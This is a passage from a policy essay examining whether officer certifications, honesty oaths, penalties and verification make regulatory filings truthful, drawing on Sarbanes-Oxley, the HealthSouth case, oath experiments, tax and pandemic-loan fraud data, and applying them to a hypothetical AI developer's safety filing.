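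The section 302 certification is qualified by the officer's knowledge. The section 906 certification has no such qualifier, but the officer commits a crime only if he or she knew the report was defective. An honest officer who signs a wrong report therefore does not face prison under either section.

Many companies responded with a practice lawyers call *sub-certification*, which the Act doesn't require. Before the chief executive signs, the heads of divisions and finance departments sign internal statements about their own figures. This forces managers to look for problems before the deadline and leaves a record of who vouched for what. It can also let everyone blame the person below. An officer who has seen clear signs of trouble can't rely on a subordinate's signature.

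### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five people who had served as its chief financial officer. One of them, Weston Smith, admitted to false certification.

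Before the trial, the judge rejected Scrushy's argument that section 906 was too vague to be constitutional. All five finance chiefs testified against him. He argued that they had committed the fraud and hidden it from him, and his lawyers attacked them as admitted liars who hoped for lighter sentences. On 28 June 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

The certifications proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to show beyond reasonable doubt that he knew the accounts were false. Upward certification would not have helped HealthSouth much, because the senior finance staff who would have signed were part of the fraud.

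The civil cases went differently. In 2007 Scrushy agreed to pay $81 million to settle with the SEC. In 2009 an Alabama judge found, on the lower civil standard of proof, that he had known about the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion. One acquittal does not show that section 906 is useless, especially as Smith pleaded guilty under it. But even with a signed certification, a regulator is likely to find it hard to prove what the signer knew.

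### Proving that "the risk is acceptable" was false

Claim (c) of the invented filing states that the remaining catastrophic risk from the release of Model M is acceptable, for the reasons given in the Annex 2 safety case. A court would probably treat this claim as an opinion, even though it does not begin with "I believe", because "acceptable" is a judgement about how much danger society should tolerate. A catastrophe after the release would not prove that the claim was false when the officer signed it.

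A prosecutor using § 1001 could try to prove one of three things:

- **The officer did not believe the claim.** The best evidence would be something the officer wrote at the time, such as a message to a colleague calling the release reckless.
- **A supporting fact was false, and the officer knew it.** The safety case might state that outside testers failed to get past the model's safeguards when two of them had succeeded.
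- **The officer concealed a material fact by a trick, scheme or device.** This would normally require a duty to disclose it, such as a rule that developers must report every successful attack on the safeguards.

The prosecutor would also have to show that the lie or the hidden fact was material and that the officer acted wilfully. Of the three, a false supporting fact looks easiest to prove, since the developer's own test records could contradict it. The officer's private opinion about acceptable risk is much harder to prove from a document.

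A civil enforcer would have more options under a rule that also banned misleading omissions. Following *Omnicare*, it could argue that a reader of claim (c) would expect qualified people to have reviewed the safety case and most of them to have supported it. If nobody reviewed it, or the safety team advised against release and the filing left that out, the claim could be misleading even if the officer sincerely believed it. One dissenting engineer out of seven would probably not be enough to make it misleading. The rule would determine whether the enforcer also had to prove a guilty state of mind, and some AI laws exempt statements made in good faith.

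The developer could reduce this risk by explaining the basis for its certification. If the filing said that the safety team was divided, why it was divided and why the officer decided to go ahead, nobody could easily claim to have been misled about those points. The explanation would also be more useful to the regulator than the word "acceptable".

### Do qualifiers empty a certification?

The argument against "to the best of my knowledge" is that it rewards ignorance. An officer who asks no questions can honestly sign almost anything, and knowing less makes signing safer. Scrushy's defence shows how far an executive can take the claim that his subordinates kept information from him. A regulator that allows the phrase could end up with certifications that are all true but contain little information about the models.

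The reply is that no officer of a large AI developer can personally know that a compute figure is correct. An officer who signs an unqualified certification is guaranteeing the work of hundreds of people. Scrupulous officers may refuse to sign, while others will guess. Guessing is the bigger danger here because, as Kagan said in answer to Omnicare, sellers have strong reasons to speak. If the developer can't release Model M without a signature, somebody will be under a lot of pressure to provide one.

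Both sides have a point, but they are mostly worried about different parts of the statement. An officer may not know whether every figure is right, but does know what he or she asked before signing. A form could therefore have the officer certify, without qualification, that he or she obtained the compute records, asked the evaluation team for every result and read its objections, and then certify to the best of his or her knowledge that the filing is accurate. Section 302 takes roughly this approach with company accounts, and the EPA's water-discharge certification is similar. An officer who asked no questions could not honestly sign such a form, and emails and colleagues could contradict one who lied about asking them.

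## Whether solemn wording makes people more honest

The Second Circuit and Jasen both suggested, without citing evidence, that the words near a signature affect how honest the signer is. Psychologists and economists have tested similar claims and found that a promise to be honest often makes people slightly more honest. More solemn wording doesn't seem to help, though most participants in the experiments had only small sums of money at stake.

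Wording could affect honesty in three ways. It could remind signers of a moral duty they might otherwise ignore. It could commit them, so that a lie would also break a promise. Or it could announce a penalty, which makes lying look riskier. "I declare under penalty of perjury" arguably does all three, so an experiment that tested only the whole phrase could not show which part worked.

Solemn wording can also backfire. Some people resent being told what to do and may break a rule as a result, a reaction psychologists call *reactance*. A request for a promise may also suggest that cheating is common. *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which students signed a no-cheating declaration for an exam. The declaration did not reduce cheating and may have increased it by changing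 what students expected of their classmates.

### A test of 21 oaths

In the largest experiment on the wording of oaths, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online tax game (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*). The experiment was a "megastudy", which tests many ideas at once on the same population. The detailed figures below come from its preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024).

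Each participant sorted numbers into odd and even against the clock and earned a penny for every second left over, 49p on average. Participants then reported their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. There was no penalty for under-reporting, so someone who had earned 49p and reported nothing kept about 17p owed to the charity.

A control group saw no oath, and everyone else saw one of 21, either before the sorting task or just before reporting. Participants agreed by ticking a box or retyping the oath, but they could continue without agreeing, as about 2 per cent did. One oath was a plain baseline, and the researchers chose the other 20 from 98 ideas that 44 experts had proposed. The table gives a selection, with the average share of the tax due that participants paid.

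| Oath | Tax paid | Participants who under-reported | Reliably better than no oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Baseline: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Baseline, naming the act: "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Baseline, plus a statement that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
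| Baseline, plus a statement that dishonest reporting is a fraudulent way to get money | 88.2% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Baseline, with "swear upon my honor" in place of "declare" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| Baseline, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| Baseline, plus an appeal to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

Ten of the 21 oaths reliably increased the tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points in the researchers' statistical model. The most effective oath named the act that the promise covered, and it cut the total tax lost from 21.9 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Luck probably inflated the best of 21 results, and a correction for this reduced the oath's estimated effect from 8.5 points to 7.4.

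Of the other successful oaths, one described honesty as all or nothing, two mentioned the harm to the Red Cross or to people in need, two said that most people approve of honest reporting or practise it, and one called honesty the signer's own responsibility. ChatGPT wrote another, which combined several of these appeals. Oaths about the signer's character, feelings of guilt or bond with society had little effect.

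In this study, the phrase "swear upon my honor" comes closest to testing solemn language. Participants who saw it paid slightly less than those who saw the plain baseline. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the solemn wording helped.

The baseline oath seemed to help slightly, but its effect was too uncertain to count among the ten. None of the other 20 oaths reliably beat it after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. So there is good evidence that a specific oath works better than no oath, but only suggestive evidence that it works better than a plain one.

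The experts could not predict which oaths would work. The forecasters were researchers who had helped design the study, outside behavioural scientists, people working in finance and insurance, members of the public and three AI chatbots, and no group picked the most effective oath. Correlations between forecast and actual effects ranged from 0.07 for the study's own researchers to 0.18 for the public and the finance workers, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers were better at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 8.8 for the public. A regulator's drafting committee is unlikely to make better predictions, so it would be wise to test a form before adopting it.

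Across all 21 oaths, the average gain was 3.9 points, or 0.09 standard deviations. Estimates of the effect have shrunk as the evidence has improved. An earlier review of 124 results put the benefit of oaths and pledges at 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

The megastudy can't fully separate the three ways wording might work. Everyone who saw the successful reminders also made a promise, and none of the oaths announced a penalty. The researchers had voted to exclude proposals that changed the setting as well as the words, for example by adding a punishment.

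Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth-telling under Oath*, invited people to sign an oath on their honour before a game in which they could profit by lying to another player. With neutrally worded instructions, signing did not change their behaviour, according to Cagala and colleagues. The oath had more effect in a version that reminded players that a lie is a lie. Reminders alone have a poor record. A large replication failed to reproduce a well-known finding from ten years earlier, in 2008, that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. A promise may work best when the signer also cannot pretend that the lie is something else.

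### Signing at the top of the form

For most of the 2010s, the best-known advice for getting honest answers on forms was to put the signature at the top. People usually sign forms at the end, after any lying is done. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that signing first would make people think about ethics before they answered.

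The paper reported two laboratory experiments with 161 participants in total, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer who had to report their mileage. Customers who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more per car than those who signed at the bottom. The difference, 10.25 per cent according to Collins in *A default of disbelief*, implied that many of those who signed at the bottom were understating their mileage.

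Governments around the world have tried moving the signature box to the beginning of a form, and one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time on the change. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that figure, along with six new studies of the idea. Its seven authors included all five who wrote the original paper. The 5,794 participants rolled dice, unscrambled words or solved number puzzles and then reported their own scores for money. The sixth study repeated the first of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. Signing first made no detectable difference to honesty in any of the six.

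Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, cars in the group that would sign at the bottom had an average of 75,035 miles on the odometer, while cars in the other group had 59,693. A gap that large would be extraordinarily unlikely if the insurer had assigned more than 13,000 customers at random, so Kristal and colleagues suspected that the randomisation had failed. In 2021 Simonsohn and colleagues published evidence that somebody had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the paper. Many Co-Authors (2023), a site where researchers comment on papers they helped write, dates the retraction notice to 13 September 2021.

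The failed studies compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom, so they do not show that signing is useless, and Kristal and colleagues explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. But a regulator has no good reason to redesign a form just to move the signature line.

### Promises and warnings compared

Announcing a penalty has had mixed results, which seem to depend largely on whether people believe the announcement. Cagala and colleagues tested such an announcement with almost 700 participants in a laboratory and online. A computer drew a number from one to six, and participants in the laboratory earned €5 if they reported a five. Before the session, one group signed a declaration that acknowledged "the principles of ethically sound behavior". A second group signed a promise to obey the rules, with a warning that violations could lead to exclusion from future experiments,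 and a third group signed nothing.

About 32 per cent of participants cheated, and neither declaration made a noticeable difference. People who scored high on a reactance questionnaire did not respond differently either. But the threat was weak, because the instructions made clear that payment depended only on the number reported, and a ban from future experiments is mild compared with five years in prison.

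A more credible threat made people more honest in an experiment in Indonesia. *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting* (Prima, Feeny and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment, which involved 599 applicants for welfare benefits in 26 villages. Each person received an envelope of picture cards showing assets such as a laptop, a motorcycle or a cow, and then had to list the assets on a form modelled on the government's own. Reporting fewer assets could bring a larger payment, and 28 per cent of participants left some out.

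Some of the forms asked for a signed honesty pledge, some warned of verification and the consequences of being caught, and some did both. The warning significantly reduced under-reporting, but the pledge did not, and the two together had a weaker effect than the warning alone. The appeal to conscience and the threat may have undermined each other, or the longer text may have been harder to follow. The experimenters checked two randomly chosen desks after the first round, so participants could see the checks that the warning described, and the study tested the effect of checking as much as the effect of wording.

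Two government trials involved businesses, which makes them more relevant to regulatory filings. Peer, Mazar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty pledges*, summarise both.

- In the United States, companies selling to the federal government reported their sales on an online form in order to pay a fee. When the form opened with a promise that the information was "true and accurate", the median company reported $445 more in sales, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in one quarter.
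- In Britain, the tax authority, HMRC, showed businesses a declaration before they filled in their VAT returns. It said that the return would be correct to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, and that false information could lead to financial penalties and prosecution. HMRC credited it with £200 million in extra tax over twelve months from 1.5 million businesses, for a one-off cost of £8,000.

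If these figures are right, a few lines of text brought in far more money than they cost. But the published account of the American trial gives little statistical detail, and the British wording combined a promise with a warning, so we can't tell which mattered. Higher reported figures also don't prove that the businesses had been lying before, since a prompt might make an honest bookkeeper check the numbers again.

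Other field trials have been less encouraging. Taxpayers in Guatemala saw an honesty pledge in the pop-up that checks whether a user is human. It had no effect, perhaps because they clicked through it to reach the form. A British local authority found no significant difference between a signed declaration at the top of a form and one at the bottom. Zickfeld and colleagues describe the field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud as mixed or null. None of these trials compared an oath, a warning and a plain signature on the same form, which is the comparison a regulator would most want.

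### Ticking, typing and signing again

Most companies now file electronically, and an officer may sign by ticking a box or typing a name. Peer and colleagues compared several formats in four online studies. Two members of the team, Mazar and Ariely, also co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper and, with many others, the megastudy. The team registered its plans for the four studies in advance and published the data, but the paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

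Participants looked for pairs of numbers that added up to ten and were paid for every puzzle they claimed to have solved. In the second study, people who had to prove their answers solved 29 per cent of the puzzles, while people who only reported their scores claimed 53 per cent. A pledge signed with a first name or initials cut this exaggeration by 28 per cent. Typed initials cut it by 26 per cent and retyping the whole pledge by 25 per cent. Signing with an anonymous ID number had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

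Typing worked about as well as signing, as long as people typed something personal. The results for tick-boxes were inconsistent. In Peer and colleagues' first study, a pledge that people only read and ticked was mostly ineffective. In their third, with 1,498 participants, reading the pledge without signing it reduced reported scores by 23 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for retyping it. They still conclude that pledges people only read and tick are mostly ineffective.

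The megastudy also found almost no average difference between ticking a box and retyping the oath. But the most effective oath raised the tax people paid by 12.6 points when they retyped it, compared with 5.0 when they ticked a box. Zickfeld told Scientific American, in *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, that retyping forces people to think more about an oath, so it might amplify one that already works.

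Companies often have to certify the same things every year, so it matters whether the effect wears off. In the fourth of the online studies, 1,505 people solved two sets of puzzles with a five-minute video in between. Without a pledge, they claimed to have solved about 40 per cent of the first set and 41 per cent of the second. Those who ticked a pledge once claimed 33 per cent and then 36 per cent, and by the last few puzzles they were claiming almost as many as people who had made no pledge. Those who ticked it again before the second set claimed 31 per cent of that set. Those who retyped the pledge claimed 28 to 29 per cent of each set, whether they typed it once or twice.

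Signing each filing therefore seems better than signing once at the start of a long relationship. But two pledges made a few minutes apart are weak evidence about the effect of a twentieth annual certification, and Paley would have expected the words to mean nothing by then.

### From small stakes to a corporate officer

IESE, a business school where one of the megastudy's authors works, announced the results under the headline *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). The study involved no companies, and its authors were unsure whether the oaths would work as well on real tax returns. The officer who signs the invented filing for Model M also differs from the study's participants in several ways.

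The most obvious difference is the money at stake. A participant could gain pennies by lying, while a developer might gain or lose a year's lead over its competitors. Peer and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to large-scale fraud. A slight reluctance to lie can outweigh 17p, but it may have very little effect when a product launch is at stake. An officer also has far more to lose than a participant if the lie comes out, so the experiments may be weak evidence either way on whether solemn wording makes officers more honest.

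Timing differs too. In nearly all these experiments, people promised to be honest before they had a chance to lie. An officer usually signs after other people have chosen the evaluations, added up the compute and written the safety case. If an engineer has already falsified a result, an oath can only prompt the officer to ask about it. A developer could partly fix this by having the engineers sign when they begin the work, although none of these studies tested this.

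The officer also works in an organisation, where shared incentives may weaken the effect of an oath. Kingsuwankul (2025), in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, had 712 people watch a video of a die roll and report the number for money. In one part of the experiment, they first chatted online in groups of three, and more than 90 per cent of those who took no oath lied. A compulsory oath reduced the likelihood of lying by nearly 20 percentage points when each person's payment depended only on their own report, but had only a marginal effect when all three had to report the same number to be paid at all. Colleagues at a developer, whose bonuses and shares may all depend on the same release, are closer to the second situation.

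Under both payment schemes, people who could choose whether to take the oath lied less often than people who had to take it, by nearly 20 points. A regulator can't easily use this finding, because if certification were optional, the developers it most needs to hear from would skip it.

Finally, lawyers usually write the text that an officer signs, and they can choose words that are hard to disprove. *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026) studies what liars do under oath. In its game, one player looks at three cards and tells another how many have stars on them. An earlier version, *Why do oaths work* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of lie. A player who falsely claims three stars will be exposed if the computer then turns over a blank card, but one who falsely claims two is safe because no single card can disprove the claim.

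The oath greatly increased truth-telling. But the players who broke it avoided lies that a card could expose and used ambiguity instead. If officers behave the same way, an oath on the invented filing might make claims (a) and (b) somewhat more honest while pushing any remaining dishonesty into claim (c), where the word "acceptable" is vague enough to allow it.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI developers' filings is that the signer should promise something specific. "The developer ran the nine evaluations in Annex 1 and no others on Model M" leaves an officer less room for self-deception than "this filing is honest", and would be easier to prosecute if false. But 18.5 per cent of the people who took the megastudy's best oath still under-reported. A partial improvement is useful to a tax authority with millions of taxpayers, but a regulator with only a few frontier developers can't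 rely on an average, because any single false filing might be important.

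## Whether penalties and checks make filings more truthful

An officer who feels no duty to keep a promise may still be truthful for fear of getting caught. Whether that fear is strong enough to prevent a lie depends on how much there is to gain from lying, how large the penalty is and how likely the regulator is to discover the truth. Evidence from tax returns, emergency loans and pollution reports suggests that checking matters a great deal more than the signature, although in most of these cases checking was not the only thing that differed.

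### What a lie costs the company

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, which economists usually trace to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, a false filing pays if:

> gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty

The right-hand side is the *expected penalty*, which is what the lie would cost on average if the company told it many times.

Suppose the developer in the invented filing has annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty is $1 million (about the size that some AI laws set), and the regulator detects one false filing in ten. The expected penalty for a false filing is then at most $100,000, which is less than two hours of the developer's revenue.

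Now suppose Model M's training compute was slightly above 10^26 operations, and admitting it would delay the release by a month and cost the developer $5 million in profit. Lying about the figure saves $5 million and costs $100,000 on average. Better detection alone wouldn't make lying unprofitable, because a developer that was certain to pay the full $1 million penalty would still come out $4 million ahead. The penalty also has to rise, and it has to rise more when lies are less likely to be detected.

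| Chance of detection | Penalty that cancels a $5 million gain | Share of the developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | 10% |
| 25% | $20 million | 4% |
| 50% | $10 million | 2% |
| 100% | $5 million | 1% |

Lord Wynford made the same objection in 1831 to a fixed £100 penalty for false customs declarations. A regulator could partly answer it by taking back the gain, for example by ordering the developer to withdraw Model M. But if the developer loses the $5 million only when caught, and the fine is still $1 million, the regulator would have to catch more than five in six liars to make lying unprofitable.

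The model leaves out some reasons to be honest. More than two-thirds of the people who took no oath in the online tax game reported their earnings correctly, although nobody would have punished them for lying. A developer caught in a lie might also lose customers, or face a False Claims Act suit if it sells to the government. These losses can be much larger than the fine, but they also depend on somebody discovering the lie.

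### What it costs the officer who signs

A company can pay its own fine and may be able to pay its officer's legal bills, but the officer must serve any prison sentence personally. The officer also receives only part of what the company gains from a lie. Personal liability can therefore make a lie not worth the risk for the officer who signs it, even when the company would still benefit overall.

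Suppose the officer would earn a $200,000 bonus if Model M came out on time, and would pay $5 million to avoid a conviction, counting prison, legal costs and the end of a career. With a 10 per cent chance of conviction, the expected cost is $500,000, more than the bonus, so the officer should refuse to sign. The company may gain $4.9 million on average from the same lie, but it needs someone to sign the false statement.

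The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent. Even when a false figure is detected, prosecutors can convict the officer only if they prove that the officer knew it was false. If they could do that in only one detected case in five, the chance of conviction would be 2 per cent and the expected cost $100,000, so the officer would expect to gain by signing. The same would be true at the full 10 per cent if the release stood to raise the value of the officer's shares by $2 million.

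HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, seems to have nearly refused to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed* reports testimony from Bill Owens, another former finance chief, at Richard Scrushy's trial. Owens said that on 5 August 2002, days after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, Smith told him that he "just couldn't sign the certifications and was quitting". Smith then drove Owens around for a couple of hours while Owens set out a plan to end the fraud, blame the resulting fall in earnings on new Medicare rules, and move Smith to a surgical division whose accounts were clean. Smith agreed to sign the next day. Seven months later he became the first of the company's executives to plead guilty.

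Owens was hardly a neutral witness, since he had pleaded guilty himself. If he told the truth, the new penalties frightened Smith and pushed his colleagues into planning to stop the fraud, though not to admit it. The SEC still received a false certification. Smith already knew about years of false accounts, so if he had refused to sign, he would have lost his job without being cleared of what he had done before. An officer who learns of a problem before signing anything can refuse much more easily.

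### Tax returns with one signature and different checks

An American taxpayer signs one declaration under penalty of perjury that covers every line of the return, but the IRS can check some lines much more easily than others. Employers report wages to the agency and withhold tax from them, while nobody sends it a comparable record of a self-employed plumber's cash income.

Taxpayers misreport far less of their income when others report it to the IRS and withhold tax from it. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) puts misreporting at 1 per cent for wages and 55 per cent for the income of sole proprietors outside farming. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that taxpayers understated their tax by an average of $126 billion a year on income with little or no outside reporting, and by $7 billion on income with substantial reporting and withholding. Underreporting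 makes up most of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. For 2022 the IRS projected a gap of $696 billion, including $539 billion from understated tax on returns filed on time.

The deterrence model predicts this pattern. An employee who understates wages contradicts a document the IRS already holds, so detection is almost certain. The plumber signs below the same perjury wording and faces the same maximum sentence.

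But employees and sole proprietors differ in other ways. People who want to hide income may choose work that lets them do it. Employers withhold most of an employee's tax before paying them, which is a stronger measure than only reporting the income. Misreporting also includes honest mistakes, and people who keep their own books will make more of them than people who copy a figure from an employer's form.

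The estimates are also uncertain. IRS examiners miss some income, so the IRS adjusts for it using a method called detection controlled estimation. This adjustment matters most where records are poorest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has pointed out that the IRS lacks the data to represent noncompliance fully in some parts of the tax system. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1 and 55 per cent, but they mean that it doesn't exactly measure the effect of third-party reporting.

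An experiment in Denmark, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), came closer to isolating the effect of checking. It covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

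The audits revealed a gap much like the American one. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3 per cent for income that third parties also reported and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Danes as a whole evaded little tax because third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. The low overall rate may be due more to how few chances they had to lie safely than to their honesty.

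People whom the authorities had audited had substantially higher self-reported income the next year, which Kleven and colleagues attribute to a higher estimate of the chance of detection. The threatening letters also raised self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the letters stated a higher probability of an audit. Because assignment was random, neither occupation nor character can explain these effects.

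The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence, because third-party reporting was not randomly assigned. The experiment also involved only individuals and their own money, so it doesn't show how a company would respond to an audit letter. It didn't test whether the same people would have reported more honestly after an oath.

Training compute could fall on either side of this divide. If a developer rents its chips from a cloud company that separately reports the usage to the regulator, the developer's figure is like an employee's wages. If the developer owns its data centres and nobody else sees the logs, the figure is like the plumber's income.

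### Pandemic loans that relied on applicants' word

In the spring of 2020 the US government lent to small businesses quickly and with very few checks. The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran two large programmes. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) made loans through banks, largely to cover wages, and the agency itself made COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans (EIDL). Ware (2023), the SBA's inspector general, told Congress that the agency, in its push for speed, had reduced or removed key controls and relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility. Before the first PPP loan went out, his office had issued two reports stressing the need for upfront checks.

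The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, required the SBA to accept self-certifications made under penalty of perjury (28 U.S.C. § 1746) for the emergency advances that came with disaster loans.

SBA OIG's *Fraud Landscape* (2023) estimates that the SBA paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans and advances, at least 17 per cent of the money in its COVID disaster loan programme and the PPP. CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans* gives the split as more than $136 billion for disaster loans and $64 billion for the PPP. SBA OIG's earlier estimates were much lower, at $86 billion for disaster loans and $20 billion for the PPP.

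The SBA disputed the total, as Good Morning America reported. It estimated likely fraud at about $36 billion. The inspector general counted *potential* fraud, which includes suspicious loans that nobody has yet investigated. Some of those borrowers will turn out to be honest, so the true figure could be well below $200 billion. Even the SBA's figure is a very large loss for programmes in which every applicant had vouched for the application.

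Punishment came slowly. By May 2023, SBA OIG had more than 90,000 actionable leads, and its cases had produced 1,011 indictments and 529 convictions, or about one conviction for every 170 leads. A lead is not a proven fraud, and investigations were still going on, so the eventual chance of punishment will be higher. But someone deciding whether to lie in 2020 could reasonably have expected to get away with it, and the expected penalty was small compared with a loan worth tens of thousands of dollars.

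The SBA began checking applications more closely in 2021. According to its report *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), the agency screened PPP applications before approving them, compared disaster-loan applications with IRS tax transcripts, and checked applicants in both programmes against Do Not Pay, the Treasury's list of people and businesses that should not receive federal money. It also used those lessons to design two new programmes, one for closed theatres and music venues and the other for restaurants. The agency estimates that fraud in each was well below 1 per cent.

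The paperwork may not explain the whole difference between that 1 per cent and the inspector general's 17 per cent. The figures come from different bodies using different definitions, and the SBA was assessing its own work. A restaurant or theatre is also easier to verify than a one-person business that may exist only on a form. The agency changed several controls at once, so its experience can't show how much the tax transcripts contributed. Nobody ran a trial in which only some applicants had to supply documents, which would have shown the effect of requiring them.

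Political opponents drew the same lesson. The SBA's report credits the Biden administration with restoring controls that the agency had lacked in 2020. Staff of the Republican-led House Committee on Small Business accused the agency's leaders under Biden of worrying too much about appearances and increasing the risk of fraud, but they also concluded that future programmes should avoid self-certification. Michael Horowitz, who chaired the committee of inspectors general overseeing pandemic spending, told ABC News that putting speed first had been "the wrong choice". That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, and Ware acknowledged that the agency had to balance preventing fraud against getting money to people who needed it immediately.

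The loans are an imperfect guide to AI filings. Some fraudsters applied with stolen identities, and the threat of perjury charges does little to deter someone who signs another person's name. A regulator knows who a frontier developer is and where its officer works. Loan fraud also brought applicants cash within weeks, whereas a false safety filing might gain a developer time. But in both cases, a government that receives more false statements than it can investigate can't rely on prosecution to deter them, however clearly the form describes the crime.

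### Sworn statements from 947 companies

American executives provided the closest thing to a test of the oath itself. On 27 June 2002, soon after WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* told the chief executives and finance chiefs of large companies to vouch under oath for reports that their companies had already filed. The order covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Each officer had two options:

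- swear to a standard statement that, to the officer's knowledge, the company's latest annual report and later filings contained no materially untrue or misleading statement; or
- swear to a statement describing the facts that would make the standard one incorrect.

Either way, the officer had to say whether the company's audit committee had reviewed the statement. Most statements were due on 14 August 2002, and the SEC published them.

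The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002) explained that the duty fell on the officers, not their companies, that the two officers had to sign separately, and that each signature needed a notary or an equivalent official. If an officer changed any of the standard text or qualified it in a covering letter, the SEC would treat the officer as having chosen the second option and expect an explanation. A newly appointed chief executive had to swear to reports filed by a predecessor.

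SEC (2002) reported that 691 companies had reports due on 14 August and that the officers of all but 16 certified them under oath. Its chairman, Harvey Pitt, said that the procedure had "had the desired effect". The missing certifications may have told investors little new, since Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, notes that all the companies that failed to certify were either bankrupt or already known to have accounting problems.

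Researchers then looked for an effect in share prices. An *event study* estimates how a share usually moves with the market, and treats any departure from that on the day being studied as an *abnormal return*. If a share that normally matches the market rises 2 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, its abnormal return is 1 per cent. A positive abnormal return when an executive swears to the accounts would suggest that investors had doubted the accounts and found the oath reassuring.

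The studies disagree. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002) examined the 688 companies they counted as facing the August deadline. They found that certification was a "non-event" both for companies whose officers certified and for those whose officers did not. In their view, investors could already tell which companies had reliable accounts.

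Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found the opposite. Companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares also narrowed, a sign that traders worried less about what insiders knew. Returns were higher for the companies whose accounts investors had most reason to doubt, namely those that were under investigation, had used Arthur Andersen (Enron's auditor) or had booked revenue aggressively.

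Hirtle found a similar effect among 40 banking groups, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. Their shares gained between 0.85 and 1 per cent in total, but the return on the day of certification was statistically significant only for groups that certified at least five days early. One explanation is that the first few oaths settled most of investors' doubts about the other groups. In the following year, analysts also disagreed less about these groups' future earnings.

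Griffin (2003) sent the SEC a study he wrote with David Lont that measured the size of share price movements, regardless of direction. Prices were unusually volatile when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley and when companies first certified. He criticised Bhattacharya and his co-authors for including the days around certification in their measure of normal volatility, which makes unusual movement harder to detect. But he interpreted the volatility as a sign that investors were uncertain about what certification would cost, which does not show that they trusted the accounts more.

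Even if the studies agreed, they could not show that the oath made executives more truthful, because they measure what investors believed. The sworn statements also covered reports that the companies had already written, so the oath could change those reports only by prompting an officer to correct them. Griffin and Lont observed that the first certifications did not lead to a large number of earnings restatements. Most of the accounts may have been accurate, or executives with false accounts may have sworn to them anyway.

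The SEC's *Commission Action Seeks Injunction, Money Penalties, Officer and Director Bar* (2003) alleges that Scrushy and other senior officers of HealthSouth discussed the coming certification in mid-2002 because they were worried about its consequences. On 14 August, Scrushy and Smith, the finance chief, swore that the company's annual report for 2001 contained no untrue statement of material fact. According to the SEC, the report overstated earnings by at least 4,700 per cent.

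A better study would compare the later accuracy of accounts at companies just above the $1.2 billion threshold with those just below it, where officers did not have to swear. But the two groups faced different rules only briefly in the summer of 2002. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced criminal penalties for false certification at the end of July, and by the end of August the SEC required certifications from all public companies. Arthur Andersen was also collapsing, and new scandals kept appearing. A researcher who found that accounts improved after the order would struggle to tell whether the order or one of these other events was the cause.

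### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

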